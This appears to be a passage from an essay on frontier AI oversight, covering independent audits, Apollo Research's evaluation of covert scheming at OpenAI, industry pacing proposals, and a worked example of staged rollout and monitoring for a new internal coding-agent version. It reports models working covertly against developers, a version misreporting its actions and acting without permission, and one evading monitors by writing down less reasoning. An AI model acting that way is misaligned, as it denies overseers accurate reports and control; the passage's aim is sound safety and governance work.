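An outsider could check whether the developer had done that. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims, and examine the whole company as well as its models. They define four levels of assurance. The first roughly matches the best current practice. They recommend the second, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

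An audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so under their proposal each finding would state the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them fails. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and automated checks would monitor settings that can change overnight.

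Auditors can verify facts about a model's surroundings fairly directly. They can test whether a sandbox has a route to the internet, compare the time of an alarm with the time of the pause, and check that the tests in a safety case used the current version. Claims about the model's behavior are much harder to verify. Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the team will assess whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developer, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether models have tried it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Good records could largely settle whether models have tried it. But nobody can count the cases the monitors missed, so whether a model's reasoning would always reveal such behavior will probably remain a matter of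 judgment.

OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to cut a finding from its reports just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The blogger objects that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Timing is also a problem, because at the recent pace OpenAI will probably release another flagship before Apollo's four months are over.

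### Slowing the pace

These checks would be easier if new models came less often, but a developer that slows down alone may lose customers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a careful developer's pause may only help less careful ones. But a promise with this exception would not apply when competition is closest, when pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest.

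Later that year, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model anyway, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's parameters better and improve its alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company may extend it. The delay is therefore more impressive than a pause after a breach, although Anthropic announced it on the day its chief executive was asking Congress to slow down other developers.

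*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law that would require developers to assess risks before training a model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if its abilities had passed set limits without matching progress on safeguards. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

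Sixty to 90 days is long by recent standards, since GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after about eleven weeks. But a delay does little to extend a model's clean record. If six more weeks kept a model in ChatGPT for 31 weeks instead of 25, it would go through about a quarter more trials, and by the 3/n rule the bound on its failure rate would fall by about a fifth. The time is more useful for specific work that must be done before the next model, such as rebuilding an insecure test environment. Anthropic seems to intend to use the delay this way, since it has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring and plans to move more than 100 others.

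Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on capability that the industry would raise as its safety methods improved. OpenAI favors measuring capability by perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss on a text, so a value of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers can predict perplexity better than any other quantity, but it is a poor guide to any particular dangerous ability. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

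Some critics of pacing want stricter limits on AI, and others want lighter ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first. President Trump argues for lighter rules on similar grounds, citing rivalry with China. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic.

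A legal minimum wait would at least reduce the penalty for being careful that weakens every voluntary promise, but it would not bind developers in other countries. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips from China so that American companies can go slower, so his plan for pacing depends partly on export controls working.

### Replacing a version in an internal agent service

Suppose a developer's staff send 2,000 tasks a day to the company's internal coding agents (all figures here are invented). The current version has handled 280,000 tasks over 20 weeks without a serious unauthorized action. By the 3/n rule, that puts the rate of such actions below about 1 in 93,000 tasks. The developer now wants to switch to a new version, made by giving the same pre-trained model more reinforcement learning.

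A new version can behave worse than the one before it, so most of the old record may no longer apply. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and worse at asking for permission before pushing ahead with a task. The developer in the example should therefore give the old version's failure rate almost no weight when estimating the new version's. The network rules, permissions, logging, responders' training and stored tests still apply unchanged. Staff can use what they know about how the old version fails to decide where to look first, but the new version may fail differently.

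The developer first has both versions repeat 10,000 stored tasks with simulated tools. Its monitors flag 6 of the old version's runs and 15 of the new one's, all for minor overreach. If the two versions were equally prone to overreach, the new one would account for 15 or more of the 21 flagged runs only about 4 percent of the time.

Staff then plant 100 examples of misbehavior in each version's records. The monitors find 90 of the old version's but only 70 of the new one's, because the new version writes down less of its reasoning. Adjusting for the missed cases gives counts of about 7 and 21, so the new version oversteps about three times as often. Someone reads all 15 of the new version's flagged cases, finds that most involve deleting temporary files without asking, and has its permission to delete files revoked. The developer then repeats the test and has the new version attack the sandbox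 before it does any real work.

The switch then takes place in stages, with the same harness throughout, so that nobody has to guess which change caused a problem.

| Stage | Share of real tasks | Permissions | Tasks | Upper bound if nothing serious happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1% | Read files and suggest changes | 140 | 2 in 100 |
| 15 days | 10% | Change copies of files | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
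| 15 days | All | Same as the old version, except deletion | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The first week can reveal only obvious faults, so most of the protection has to come from the narrow permissions. Even after the last stage, the new version would need about four more months without a failure to match the old version's record, and at the recent pace of releases, the next version would come out before then. The developer can never rely on a long record here, so it has to keep the damage from any single failure small.

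Before the switch begins, managers should agree on what would trigger a return to the old version. One attempt to gain access that the task did not grant should be enough, even if the barrier stopped it, and so should one false report about what the agent did. Minor faults might justify a return once they reach twice the old version's rate. A responder on duty should be able to order the return without asking anyone, but restarting the new version should require a fresh review. Perhaps no outside rule requires any of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers internal use only in some cases.

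Going back to the old version is the wrong response to some problems. If someone finds a hole in the sandbox or a gap in the records, the old version is exposed too, and the developer has to stop both. Going back also does not undo what the new version has already done, so staff must check the files it changed and cancel the logins it used. The old version may be unable to continue tasks the new one left half finished, so those have to wait for a person. The developer can go back only while the old version is still running and works with the current harness. CAISO had no such option when its new market software caused trouble. Keeping the option open for a few months takes some computing capacity and the work of maintaining two versions at once.
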